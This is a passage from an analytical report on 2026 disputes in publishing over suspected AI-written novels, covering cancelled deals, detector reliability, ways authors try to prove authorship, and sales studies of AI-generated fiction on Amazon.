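About three weeks after Gerald's agency started submitting the novel, according to Niumata, an editor noticed odd, overly symmetrical comparisons and a flatness where a first novel would normally be rough but alive. The agents then spoke at length with Falade about how he had written the book, and believed him when he denied using AI. More questions followed, and the agents say parts of his story changed at a meeting on 29 July. They withdrew the novel and cut ties with him, citing a "need to have total faith".

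They told publishers by email that they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved" or back up Falade's assurance that he hadn't used AI in writing or editing it. They did not accuse him of having AI write the book. Gerald still called the novel "genius" afterwards, regardless of how it was drafted.

Gerald told The Bookseller that Falade had given conflicting answers about his use of AI, according to KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026). The conflict is hard to judge because the agency has not said what those answers were. Falade denies writing the book with AI but acknowledges using it for research. His answers could have conflicted even if he wrote every sentence himself, for example if he first said he had used no AI and later mentioned the research. The agents would have had a much better reason to leave if he first said he had drafted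 a chapter alone and later said a chatbot had helped.

According to Plagiarism Today, Falade says nobody asked him. The agents say they checked with him during the submission process. Falade may have meant that no publisher or journalist asked. Otherwise one side is wrong, and a dated email about the conversation might show which.

#### The count of dashes and contrasts

Arts Lounge NYC reported that AI detectors had raised the concerns that stopped the sale. Gerald denies that his agency used one, and SmarterArticles reports that he had found Falade's explanation clear and credible at the time. But some trade publications said they had run the novel through the detector Pangram, according to SmarterArticles. Falade says a journalist also submitted it to detection software without his knowledge or consent. According to the resulting report, the novel contained 18 "not X, but Y" constructions,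 such as "not anger, but grief", and 46 em-dashes.

The software therefore made the count, at the request of a journalist whom SmarterArticles doesn't name. The figures mean little without the length of the text. In a novel of 80,000 words, 46 em-dashes would be about one every 1,700 words, or one every six pages. Plenty of novelists used more than that long before chatbots. Eighteen "not X, but Y" contrasts would be about one every 4,400 words. But if the journalist submitted only a 5,000-word sample, there would be a dash about every 109 words and a contrast about every 280, and the contrasts would be frequent enough to deserve attention.

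#### What Falade offers in his defence

Falade says the story, characters, structure and voice are his, and cites time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. He says he ran an open-source language model on his own computer for research, including the chemistry of disposing of a body. A crime writer has an obvious reason to keep such questions off a company's servers. But a local model can also write prose, and no outside company would have a record of what he asked it, so his admission is weak evidence for either side.

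According to Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter*, he also told The Guardian that the manuscript had gone through several readings by agents and editors, and that it was "difficult to believe" they would all have missed AI-generated text. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because nobody knows how many of the fourteen bidders had used chatbots enough to recognize AI text, and at least one editor raised concerns about the prose.

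Plagiarism Today finds it telling that the agents withdrew the book before the publisher could cancel the deal. An agent usually earns 15%, so they gave up at least $300,000. They presumably had serious doubts, but they could have withdrawn the novel while still far from believing that AI wrote it. An agent who sells a book that later turns out to be AI-generated may lose the trust of every editor who bid for it, which is worth more than one commission.

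According to Axios, Deadline reported that the decision was ultimately about money, because AI use might leave the novel and any film of it without copyright protection. Falade told The Wall Street Journal that he had been unable to sleep or eat well. He has hired a lawyer and says he will keep trying to publish the book. Jeff Sneider, the Hollywood journalist who broke the story, expected that Falade would have to return his advance.

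### Two more cancellations in November

The German publisher Rowohlt had planned to release a novel by Thélyson Orélien in spring 2027. In November, Entangled Text reported that Rowohlt had cancelled the edition, citing undisclosed use of generative AI, which the publisher said undermines authorship. It is unclear whether Orélien accepts the allegation or what Rowohlt based it on. Entangled Text is the blog of a company that sells AI writing tools, so its report needs confirmation from a source with less of a stake in the subject.

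Later that month, the London agent Sara O'Keefe dropped the novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens after a British publisher tested her novel *Wild Horse Country* with Pangram. O'Connor Mertens denies that AI wrote any of it. She had shown O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans, according to the letter that Schmidt reprinted. O'Keefe still wrote that "there is now a significant question-mark over the novel".

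O'Keefe had already sold the book to the German publisher Ullstein in a two-book pre-empt, an offer made early to stop other publishers from bidding, and had offers from the Netherlands and Italy, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026). O'Keefe is now reportedly unwinding these deals. A source told Sneider that the American rights had been about to sell for "a ton" of money. O'Connor Mertens is taking legal advice.

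The person whose software result ended the deals didn't have to justify it to any of the foreign publishers. An agent normally sends the same manuscript to many countries at once, so a doubt raised in London can lead a publisher in Berlin to cancel a contract within days. In *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection*, a comment piece for The Bookseller, the literary scout Kelly Farber called for collective action against what she described as exploding "witch hunts".

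### What the outcomes have in common

| Work | Public evidence | Author's answer | Stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shy Girl* | Pangram score of 78%; readers' lists of tells | Denies using AI; says her editor did | On sale in Britain, with about 1,800 print copies sold | Hachette withdrew it |
| *The Future of Truth* | Invented quotations | Admits using AI and takes responsibility | Published | Author promised corrections |
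| "The Serpent in the Grove" | Pangram score of 100% | No reply to The Verge | Published as a prize winner | Granta's publisher left the question open |
| *Daggermouth* | Pangram result in a study of ebooks | Denies using AI | Bestseller | Simon and Schuster kept it |
| *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* | An editor's doubts; counts of two tells; agents' report of changed answers | Denies AI writing; admits research | Sold, due in 2028 | Agents withdrew it |
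| Orélien's novel | Rowohlt's statement | Unclear | German edition due in 2027 | Rowohlt cancelled it |
| *Wild Horse Country* | One detector's flag; two others found no AI | Denies AI writing | Unpublished, with several foreign deals | Agent withdrew it |

The consequences for the accused writers did not closely match the strength of the public evidence. Rosenbaum's false quotations were the easiest fault to prove, and he promised corrections to later editions. The public evidence against Falade was among the weakest, yet he lost the largest known deal of anyone who was dropped. His agents may know something they haven't disclosed, but that possibility isn't evidence against him.

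Sales fit the pattern better. The only novel with large sales kept its publisher, while every other novel lost a deal. A publisher that drops a bestseller loses income it already has, but one that drops a novel due in 2028 loses only possible income and avoids paying much of the advance. Simon and Schuster's argument about false positives applies just as well to *Wild Horse Country*, where the detectors actually disagreed, but that novel had no readers to defend it.

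The stage of publication could explain the same results, because most of the unsold novels were unpublished. Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl* even though it was already in British shops, so publication alone does not protect a book. But its American edition was still to come, and one case can't show which explanation is right.

Who makes the decision also matters. Agents withdrew Falade's and O'Connor Mertens's novels, so the publishers never had to defend a judgment about AI in public. Agents need editors' trust to sell their other clients' work, and may reasonably fear that one disputed book will make editors doubt the rest. A publisher with a popular author has more reason to doubt the detector.

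Press attention can force a decision, as it did when The New York Times contacted Hachette, but it doesn't determine the outcome. Simon and Schuster kept *Daggermouth* after an article in a national magazine. O'Keefe dropped her client the day she heard about the Pangram result, before Sneider reported it. Friedman told KERA that publishers are responding to a public backlash. Agents seem to act out of fear of a backlash even when no reporter has contacted them.

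Admitting AI use doesn't reliably help an author either. Rosenbaum had disclosed it before anyone complained, which spared him an accusation of lying. But The New York Times cut ties with a freelance journalist who admitted using AI to write a book review, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. In an essay for Fortune (2026), a memoirist who wrote openly with AI said that agents and publishers "vanish" when shown how the book was made. The memoir had scored 9.5 out of 10 in a competition run by Publishers Weekly, and the book review magazine Kirkus had praised it. Because such rejections happen before any deal is made, they never make the news as cancelled deals.

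Seven public cases are too few for firm conclusions, and they are not a representative sample, because the public does not hear about manuscripts that an editor tests, discusses with the author and publishes as planned, or that an agent quietly drops. An accused bestseller that lost its publisher, or an accused debut that kept one, would count against the explanation based on sales. Niumata sees no standard behind the decisions. She complains that one publisher released an accused book on schedule in the same week that a separate seven-figure deal collapsed over suspicion alone.

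### The claim that Black authors are accused more readily

Falade told The Guardian that three Black authors had received major deals in 2026 and that all three "later had deals cancelled or disrupted following suspicions about AI". He thought this reflected an assumption that when a Black writer's work attracts attention, it can't be their own. He also said popular white writers talk openly about using AI and are "still doing fine". Arts Lounge NYC's *Artificial Intelligence Allegations a Modern Gatekeeping* (2026) names Ballard and Wolfe as the other two.

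By that count, Black authors wrote at least three of the five novels in the table. If one in ten authors with major deals were Black, and accusations fell at random, the chance that at least three of five accused authors would be Black would be just under 1%. If the share were one in five, the chance would be about 6%. Both shares are only illustrations, but the results suggest that the pattern isn't trivial.

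The calculation also makes the case look stronger than it is. Falade pointed to the pattern after seeing the accusations, and people can find a striking pattern in almost any handful of events. The five novels are the ones that became news, not a random sample of accused books. The outcomes don't correspond to the authors' race either. Arts Lounge NYC wrote that Wolfe's deal was cancelled too, but Simon and Schuster kept *Daggermouth*.

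How each accusation started also affects how much room there was for prejudice. Chakrabarty's study covered thousands of ebooks, so nobody had to suspect Wolfe personally for Pangram to test her novel, though journalists chose which result to write about. There was more room for prejudice in Falade's case, because the editor who found his comparisons odd probably knew something about him. Pangram receives only the text, but people can still be biased in deciding whose text to submit and whom to believe afterwards. Some of the abuse that followed the accusation against Ballard was openly racist, but that doesn't establish why readers first suspected the book.

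Language could produce a racial disparity even if nobody knew who the author was. The Pan African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* argues that schools in Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana taught generations of students a formal English shaped by British education. A Nigerian writer may use "whilst" and "amongst", or a long, balanced sentence that seems serious in Nigeria but artificial to an American editor. This could apply to Falade, since the editor reportedly objected to symmetry. It would not explain the accusations against Ballard, who lives in California.

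The article cites the Stanford study of detectors and non-native English speakers, but concedes that newer tools may do better, as Pangram did in the company's own test. Many educated Nigerians also grow up using English, so a study of foreign learners may not apply to them. Arts Lounge NYC also draws a comparison with Chinua Achebe and Amos Tutuola, whose early work Western publishers and critics rejected or treated with condescension. Those reactions are relevant background, but thinking that a novel lacks form is different from doubting that its author wrote it.

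Falade's comparison with white writers depends on what those writers admit to. Olga Tokarczuk, the Polish Nobel laureate, said in May that she had asked an AI model which songs her characters might have danced to. Lvovsky writes in *Imagination Aligned* that the press then ran headlines saying she had used AI to write her novel, and that she had to respond publicly. Like Falade, she admitted to using AI for research, but she had a large body of work from before chatbots, and the complaint was not that her sentences read like a machine's. A first-time novelist of any race would find it harder to get the same trust.

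An experiment could separate the effect of race from those of reputation and style. Researchers could measure prejudice by giving editors the same pages under names that suggest different backgrounds and asking how likely it is that AI wrote them. They could also measure errors in the detectors that publishers use by running them on a large sample of pre-2022 fiction by Nigerian, Black American and white American authors. Neither test could determine whether Falade wrote his own book.

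## How authors try to prove they wrote their books

Within a week of Hachette's withdrawal of *Shy Girl*, the thriller writer Andrea Bartz had published an op-ed about it in The New York Times and was discussing it on WNYC's *Writing Novels in the Age of A.I*. She feared that readers would stop trusting authors once they could no longer tell human prose from a chatbot's. In a newsletter post the following week, *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?*, she imagined spiteful writers ruining their rivals and political figures getting unflattering books cancelled before publication. In November she told WIRED that anyone could now accuse anyone of using AI, and that an accusation could do damage without solid evidence, according to a Chinese-language summary, 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026). Her next novel, due in 2027, includes chat logs and marketing copy that she wrote in imitation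 of a language model, and she worries that someone will think a model wrote them.

Publishing researcher Rachel Noorda asked in Publishers Weekly (2026) how authors who hadn't used AI would "prove the 'humanness' of their writing" as accusations became more common. WIRED found no generally accepted way to do it. Authors can offer several kinds of records, but each supports a narrower claim than "I wrote this book".

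### Drafts, notes and messages

Most accused authors first offer their drafts as evidence. Jerry Falade cites time-stamped drafts, and Kathryn O'Connor Mertens showed her agent eleven drafts and a notebook. A set of drafts makes it unlikely that someone typed a single request into a chatbot and submitted the result.

Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, argues that many writers who use AI also have notes and drafts of their own. A novelist who is stuck can give a chatbot all her notes and drafts, then ask it over many conversations to close a plot hole in chapter 4, find a better ending or fix the pacing. She would have genuine drafts from every stage, but the last would include AI-generated text. Her notes would also help the chatbot produce a more publishable book. Friedman therefore advises writers not to go out of their way to create a paper trail.

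She is right that the number of drafts proves little, but their contents can help show who wrote the book. If a suspect paragraph appears in rough form in the first draft and changes a few words at a time, a chatbot probably didn't supply it at the end. Someone could also run a detector on every draft in date order. A jump from mostly human to mostly AI between two drafts would show which revision to examine. O'Connor Mertens's agent, Sara O'Keefe, is unlikely to have checked all eleven drafts this way, since she dropped her client the day she heard about the Pangram result.

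Drafts can also count against an author. Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die") was on the longlist for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, when he was accused of using AI. *Allégations d'IA* (Glorieux, 2026) reported that by 17 October he had given up trying to document the book's origins. His Quebec publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, said it had supported him in gathering the evidence. *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* (Fabris, 2026) reported that Boréal broke with him four days later, announcing that it had found traces of AI in the metadata of his working files, the information software stores about how and when each file was made.

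Orélien still denies using AI and insists that he wrote the book himself, according to RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026). Unlike a detector score, the traces don't depend on his style. But Legouge (2026), in *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score*, points out that they don't show exactly what the AI did. A trace might come from a chatbot that wrote a chapter or from an assistant that corrected the spelling. Comparing the text before and after the AI changed it could distinguish the two.

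### Version histories and logged keystrokes

Bartz writes her thrillers in Google Docs, which automatically saves earlier versions of a document. This version history shows how the text changed between finished drafts. If 4,000 polished words appear in a chapter at once, the author needs to explain where they came from. The explanation may be innocent, since many people write in one program and paste into another. A history without large pastes rules out pasting in long passages from a chatbot, but the author could still have retyped them from another screen.

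Vera Kurian, a novelist Bartz quotes, suggested judging how people write instead of what they write. Kurian types 50 to 60 words a minute with many typos, pauses to think, goes back two paragraphs to correct a word and deletes whole passages she decides are stupid. A chatbot produces a long block of text at once. Software that logged each keystroke could record the difference, and Bartz soon learned that a company called Puddin' already offered something similar.

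WIRED's November report covered five more tools: Workings, Blindproof, Wintertext, Human Ink and ObraVera. Their makers say the tools variously record an author's typing, save a document's revisions or give a text a dated digital fingerprint.

Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told WIRED that even a complete typing record doesn't rule out AI, because a person can retype a chatbot's text or have a program type it automatically. Spero sells a competing way of checking authorship, but his objection is sound. At 50 words a minute, copying out an 80,000-word novel takes about 27 hours, which is not much work for a six-figure advance. Keystroke logs do make cheating harder, because plain copying would probably show few deletions and no long pauses over a difficult scene, so a careful cheat would have to fake them.

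Writing logs can also make honest writers look suspicious. Novelists switch between documents, rewrite old chapters and dictate ideas into their phones, and no single program captures all of it. Gaps in the log could make it seem that the author is hiding something. A log also doesn't record who came up with the story. One of Bartz's readers pointed out that an author could have a chatbot outline every chapter, then type all the prose herself and have a complete log of the typing.

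Bartz sees no obvious way to prove who wrote a short piece. When she posted a writing tip online, a stranger called it "infomercial slop", and she wondered how she could show that the words were hers.

### Hashes and timestamps

Some of the tools rely on cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from the contents of a file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a modern hash, nobody can in practice construct a second file that matches an existing code. The author sends the code to an outside service, which stores it with the date and time and never needs to see the novel. If someone later doubts the draft, the author produces the file and anyone can recalculate the code. A match proves that the file existed in that form by that date.

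A timestamp doesn't prove who composed the text. An author could generate a chapter with ChatGPT, timestamp it a minute later, and have valid proof that the chapter existed that afternoon. ObraVera can show when someone registered a text and who submitted it, but its developer admits that it cannot independently establish whether AI wrote the text.

A timestamp prevents an author from changing the date on a draft, which is easy to do with ordinary files. It would be nearly enough proof by itself for a draft timestamped before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For later drafts, it mainly helps establish the order of events, and only if the author timestamped them at the time, because a timestamp added after an accusation can't show that a draft existed months earlier.

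### Signed declarations and labels

The Authors Guild offers a label called Human Authored. To use it, an author signs a licence agreement promising that people wrote all but a trivial amount of the text. The Guild launched the label for its members in January 2025 and opened it in March 2026 to anyone whose book is published in the United States. By then more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Publishers Weekly (2026).

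The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows spelling and grammar tools that make word-level corrections. Using AI to rewrite full sentences disqualifies a book if more than a trivial amount of the rewritten text remains. The FAQ accepts brainstorming and outlining with AI only "at a very high level", and it treats AI-developed characters and plots as contrary to the spirit of the label, even if no AI-generated sentence remains. The Guild's March announcement was less strict, saying that outlining with AI didn't disqualify a book. An author who certified her novel under the March terms might hesitate to do so under the current ones.

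The Guild does not read or test the book first. Non-members must prove their identity and pay $10 per title, and the Guild limits how many new titles an author can register each year. Each book gets a number that anyone can look up in a public database. An author who lies can face claims for breach of the licence, trademark infringement and possibly consumer fraud.

Bartz wrote in her op-ed that many such labels rely on the honour system and lack enforcement. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, replied that few people who had knowingly used AI to write would sign a document spelling out their liability in bold. According to the FAQ, publishers rely on the same kind of promise whenever they sign an author.

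The comparison with book contracts is fair, but it also shows the label's weakness, because those contracts didn't prevent the disputes over *Shy Girl* and later books. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a deliberate cheat. For an innocent author under suspicion, the label adds little to her denial beyond showing that she was willing to risk a lawsuit.

Rasenberger told Bartz that the Authors Guild was considering spot checks with Pangram or a similar detector, with a robust appeals process. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, the Guild ran ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier through five detectors, and Pangram flagged none of the text. That is reassuring about false positives, but the Guild didn't test whether Pangram caught AI-generated text, which a spot check would need to do.

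In Britain, the Society of Authors runs a Human Authored scheme in partnership with the Guild. Authors sign a declaration, and readers can search a database of their books. The British scheme permits AI for spelling, grammar, research and brainstorming, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. Books by People, a British start-up, certifies publishers instead of individual titles. It combines human evaluation, analysis of texts and a review of the publisher's editorial process (Publishers Weekly, 2025).

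Another company, Verify My Writing, uses Pangram's technology to test each text before certifying it. It correctly classified both a sample of Bartz's own prose and ChatGPT's imitation of it. Later the newsletter writer Ron Charles gave ChatGPT the transcript of his interview with the company's founder and asked for a 500-word story in his own voice. Verify My Writing certified the story as "100% Human Based". The whole process cost $10 and took 90 seconds. The transcript may have helped, since real speech could make AI text look more human. Even so, a certificate that anyone can get so easily for a chatbot's work does little to protect honest writers, and Bartz withdrew her earlier optimism about the service.

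### Who should have to prove it

Rasenberger told WIRED that asking authors for extra evidence that they are human is an unreasonable burden. The Guild opposes making recording tools compulsory and warns writers against accusing colleagues lightly. It argues that publishers should never cancel a contract or pull a book because of accusations or detector scores alone, and that doing so would be a material breach (a serious violation of the contract). It wants publishers to disclose how they use detectors and to give authors "a fair and full opportunity to defend themselves".

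The literary agent Erin Niumata thinks a detector's score should be "a prompt to ask better questions" about drafts, dated files and how the book developed, rather than a verdict. She argues that openness about these things protects honest writers far better than a detector does.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because an author who gets a fair hearing will still need evidence, and most authors have drafts. They differ over a writer who kept no records. Under Niumata's approach, her lack of drafts could count against her, while the Guild would leave the accuser to prove the case. The novelist Vanessa Riley complains that authors are already "increasingly expected to prove they wrote their own books".

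Whether an author should have to prove she wrote her book depends on whether she has signed a contract. Before she signs, an agent or publisher can turn down her novel for any reason, so a request for drafts gives her a chance she might not otherwise get. After she signs, a publisher that says she broke the contract would normally have to prove it in court, and it shouldn't be able to avoid that by demanding that she prove she didn't.

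Authors have seldom tested their evidence of authorship in practice. Friedman notes that no one seems to be suing over these cases. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and authors would have to hand over their files to the other side. She also told WIRED that agents and publishers were unlikely to adopt any authentication system that required extra money or time, and that people could forge the evidence even under a common standard.

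Niumata's approach also needs a rule about what happens after the questions. O'Connor Mertens had drafts and notes, but the Pangram result still outweighed them. An agent or publisher who asks for records should be able to tell the author what would clear her, because otherwise she does a lot of work after the decision has been made.

### Records of an editor's changes

Most of these methods are meant for an author defending her own sentences, but Mia Ballard says an editor's use of AI put the suspect sentences in her novel. She therefore needs to show what the text was like before the edit and who changed it. In *Novels, AI and "Evidence"* (2026), Timothy Trainer, a novelist and intellectual property lawyer, asks whether authors must now keep their editors' notes and edits as well as their own daily changes. Orélien's case prompted his question, but it fits Ballard's case even better.

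| Record | What it would show about the edit | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamped hash of the draft, made before she sent it | The exact text that existed before the edit | Whether AI had helped write that draft |
| Returned file with tracked changes | Which words changed | Whether the editor or a chatbot composed the new ones |
| Version history of a shared document | Which account made each change, and whether large blocks arrived at once | Where those blocks came from |
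| Log of the editor's keystrokes | Whether the editor typed the changes gradually | Whether the editor was copying from a chatbot |
| Editor's signed promise not to use AI | What the editor had agreed to | Whether the editor kept the promise |

The first two records together would help Ballard most, because she would only have to show that the flagged passages first appeared in someone else's edit, not that a machine wrote them. To show that she didn't know about any AI use, she would rely mostly on her messages with the editor.

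A Human Authored label could not have settled the dispute over *Shy Girl*. The scheme was open only to Guild members when the novel first went on sale. Even if Ballard had been eligible, she could have signed the declaration in good faith and still been wrong about the text, if her account is true.

An author hiring an editor can create most of this evidence at almost no cost. She can email the draft before editing starts, insist on tracked changes and have the editor agree in writing not to use a chatbot. Tracked changes would also let her see, before publishing the book, how much of her wording the editor had cut or replaced.

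## How much AI-written fiction is sold, and whether more is inevitable

The withdrawal of *Shy Girl* started an argument about whether anyone can keep AI-generated novels out of bookshops. In March 2026, The New York Times reported that some people in publishing expected more of them to get past editors at major publishers. Thad McIlroy, the consultant who had brought the paper the story, said, "It's not merely inevitable. We're in the midst of it."

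Others thought refusing AI-written books could still work. The Spectator's *Book publishers must fight back against AI* (2026) called AI writing "God-awful" and said it lacked the vulnerability that makes readers identify with a writer. In AI Humanist, Bruce Barcott took the cancellation as a sign that book buyers are paying for an authentic author as well as a story. He also thought Hachette's executives would sell AI-written bestsellers tomorrow if they believed they could.

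"Inevitable" can mean that people will keep producing AI-generated novels, that readers will buy them, or that major publishers will knowingly sell them. The evidence that people will keep producing them is overwhelming. There is also good evidence that unlabeled, self-published AI books sell, but much less evidence that a major publisher will soon openly publish one.

### How many such books people produce

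*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that new book releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 as language models spread. By 2025, more than half of new releases contained AI text, judging by a detector's results on short previews. Shout Out UK (2026) reported that in a 2025 survey by the book-promotion company BookBub, 45% of more than 1,200 authors said they used generative AI, though that could include using it for research or marketing.

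The best-known producer of AI-written fiction is a South African romance writer who uses the pseudonym Coral Hart. She says she has published 371 titles since February 2025, or more than four a week. She told the news agency AFP, in an interview published in The Straits Times as *370 books in 20 months* (2026), that she had worked in publishing for 14 years and written several dozen books without AI before she started using it.

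Hart said a chatbot asked simply to write a book produces "a flaming dumpster fire of trash". She first sets out the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines. She uses ChatGPT for dialogue, Claude for structure and Grok for sex scenes. At first she generated a paragraph at a time, with two or three prompts for each, but her system can now draft a whole book in one sequence. AI then revises the draft to fix dropped plot threads, flat middles and changes in a character's eye color. Finally, a human proofreader removes any remaining signs of AI writing and does some rewriting.

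Hart's sales are hard to establish. Early in 2026, The New York Times reported that she had produced more than 200 romance novels in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per title. In October she told AFP that she had sold more than a million books by her own estimate and earned over $1 million so far that year. A month later The Guardian reported that her 370 AI novels had earned her "high six figures", according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). The million books may include some she wrote before using AI, and the two income figures may cover different periods or treat costs differently. Nobody outside her business appears to have checked these figures. Hart also has a financial interest in appearing successful, because she teaches her method and is about to launch software for AI authors.

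People also use AI to generate a great deal of fiction that they never publish. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT that users had agreed to share. More than a third involved fiction, including original stories, role-play, fan fiction and erotica. One user returned to the same time-travel story in more than 30 conversations, making a scarf magical or moving the heroine to another school. Another user fed each chapter of a fan-fiction serial to ChatGPT to get a version of the next one, rather than wait two weeks for the real author's.

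A few heavy users account for much of this fiction, and everyone in the data had chosen to use a research interface on a website for AI developers. The share among ordinary ChatGPT users could be quite different. Still, publishers and booksellers can't limit the stories people generate for themselves, and some people may read those stories instead of buying books.

### What Amazon's sales records show

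In July 2026, Chakrabarty and colleagues published the most detailed study of sales. They started with self-published genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026 and dropped titles that had hardly sold, meaning those that had never ranked better than 1.5 million. They then drew a random sample of 15,000, balanced by genre and release date, and had usable sales data for 14,419. One of the Big Five publishers supplied daily sales figures up to the end of June 2026. The study's Pangram results led to the accusation against *Daggermouth*, whose author denies using AI.

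The researchers obtained the full text of every book from its author, a library or Amazon, and ran it through Pangram chapter by chapter. A book's score was the share of its windows that Pangram labeled anything other than human. They classed a score of zero as no AI text, anything up to 25% as light and anything higher as substantial. These are the shares for each group, counting sales from preorders to 90 days after release:

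| Detected AI text | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On average, a book with substantial AI text sold a little over half as many copies as a book with none. But the group's share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful of these books took in $643,000 on 80,431 sales in its first year, and each of the top 15 took in at least $220,000, before Amazon's cut. The highest-earning author's eight AI-heavy books brought in $1.7 million, so an author can make money from such books without matching Hart's huge output.

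The researchers ranked the sampled books in each genre by Amazon sales rank and kept the top 25. These rankings differ from Amazon's bestseller lists because most books on those lists were not in the sample. By mid-2026, books with light or substantial AI text held about 40% of the top 25 places, and the share of new entrants with substantial AI text had reached 31%. Among the top 5% of titles by early sales over the whole period, 73% had no AI text and 10% had a substantial amount.

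### Whether AI books take sales from human authors

The study argues that AI books dilute the market: so many cheap books compete for readers that each one earns less. Its most quoted comparison, which the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy highlighted in its summary, is weaker than it looks. The total number of released books grew 38-fold over the period, while quarterly sales grew only sevenfold. The sample has no books from before 2023, so the running total starts with a single quarter's releases. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, that total would have grown 13-fold by early 2026. Quarterly sales would have grown much less, because novels tend to sell best when they are new.

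Comparing each book's first 90 days avoids this problem. Average revenue per book fell between 2023 and 2025 releases in six of the eight genre groups, and in seven when only books with no AI text are counted. Human authors were therefore earning less per book too, so the arrival of weak AI titles was not the only reason the average fell.

Other changes could have lowered earnings in the same years, such as the cost of advertising, which the researchers could not observe. They argue that a general downturn should have affected every genre, yet revenue for books with no AI text rose 35% in fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. This group, which includes the kind of novel Ballard writes, was the last to see AI text and had the least of it. But one exception is limited support for their argument, because fantasy or horror may have become more popular.

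Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books increased consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) by 7% in 2025. They found that books containing AI text were of lower quality on average, measured by how much people used them, but that the large number of releases included more modestly good books. A reader who wants another small-town romance every two days may therefore benefit, even though the same change reduces a romance writer's income.

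### How far the sales figures depend on Pangram

Chakrabarty's percentages all come from one detector, Pangram. The researchers found the same pattern at other thresholds. With a cut-off of 50% instead of 25%, the substantial group shrinks to 15.0% of titles and 7.9% of sales. But changing the threshold doesn't test whether Pangram labeled the text correctly. Some books in the substantial group may also be human drafts that AI polished.

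The light group is the least certain, because a novel counts as free of AI text only if Pangram flags none of its windows. If a human-written novel has 200 windows, each with an independent 0.04% risk of a false flag, it has about an 8% chance of ending up in the light group by mistake. The company reported that error rate for whole texts with this version. If the risk per window were one in 600, the chance would be about 28%. Random errors alone could not put a human-written novel in the substantial group.

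Pangram can also miss AI text, particularly from specially trained models, so the true share could be higher. Until recently, few other detectors were reliable enough on new models to check its results. *IdeaLens* (2026) tested several detectors on stories by four models released in the second half of 2026. Pangram 4 flagged at least 99% of each model's stories. ProseLens, another detector based on wording, flagged 98.8% of the stories by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but only 17.2% of those by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

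That changed in December, when *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reported that leading general-purpose models, when simply asked, can identify AI prose about as well as Pangram 4.1. They can also explain their answers. Chakrabarty's group could run one of these models on a few hundred books from the Amazon sample and see where its results differed from Pangram's. Other researchers couldn't easily do this because the texts are under copyright and the sales data are proprietary. An independent check would be welcome because a publisher supplied the sales data, and several large publishers are suing AI companies over training on books. Evidence that AI books hurt human authors' sales could help those publishers in court.

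### Whether buyers know or mind

None of the 14,419 books disclosed whether it contained AI text. Their sales show that people will buy AI-generated fiction when nobody tells them what it is. Hart mentions AI only when a sales platform requires it. She says she has received tens of thousands of hateful messages and several death threats. That is an understandable reason for silence, but it also suggests that she would lose readers if she labeled her books.

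*Is This Book AI-Generated?*, published in September 2026, looked at how often Amazon customers suggest in their reviews that AI wrote a book. It covered 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 nonfiction bestsellers in eight categories, and 4.4% of the reviews suggested this. The share was highest for books about generative AI, at 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews), followed by gardening books, at 5.7%. Reviewers of the gardening books pointed to authors who didn't seem to exist and to AI-generated pictures.

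Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing, while others independently reported the same concrete evidence about one book. The most accused book averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI. The study collected the reviews between 28 February and 7 March 2026, just before Hachette's cancellation made the subject familiar to many more readers. It also left out fiction, where there are fewer facts to check and readers have to rely more on style. Low complaint rates don't mean customers accept AI text, because most may not have noticed any.

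In a YouGov poll, 56% of Americans wanted to be told before starting a book whether its author had used AI, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Readers Want AI Disclosure, Says YouGov Poll Conducted with Black Château Enterprises*. Many said they would feel less fulfilled if they found out afterwards. Readers who want to know may still buy the book, and people don't always shop as they tell pollsters they will. The Wall Street Journal's August report, reprinted by To Vima, describes public opinion as still largely against AI-generated text but increasingly tolerant of AI for research and outlining.

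Experiments on disclosure are consistent with the poll. The study of Amazon reviews cites research in which people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when told that AI had made them. Hart finds this kind of reaction unreasonable. Critics had praised Thélyson Orélien's novel before he was accused of using AI, which he denies, and she asked AFP, "do you hate it, or do you hate AI?" But a person who admired a painting can reasonably feel cheated after learning it is a forgery. If Barcott is right that the author is part of what readers pay for, a label gives them information about the product.

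### Trained writers against language models

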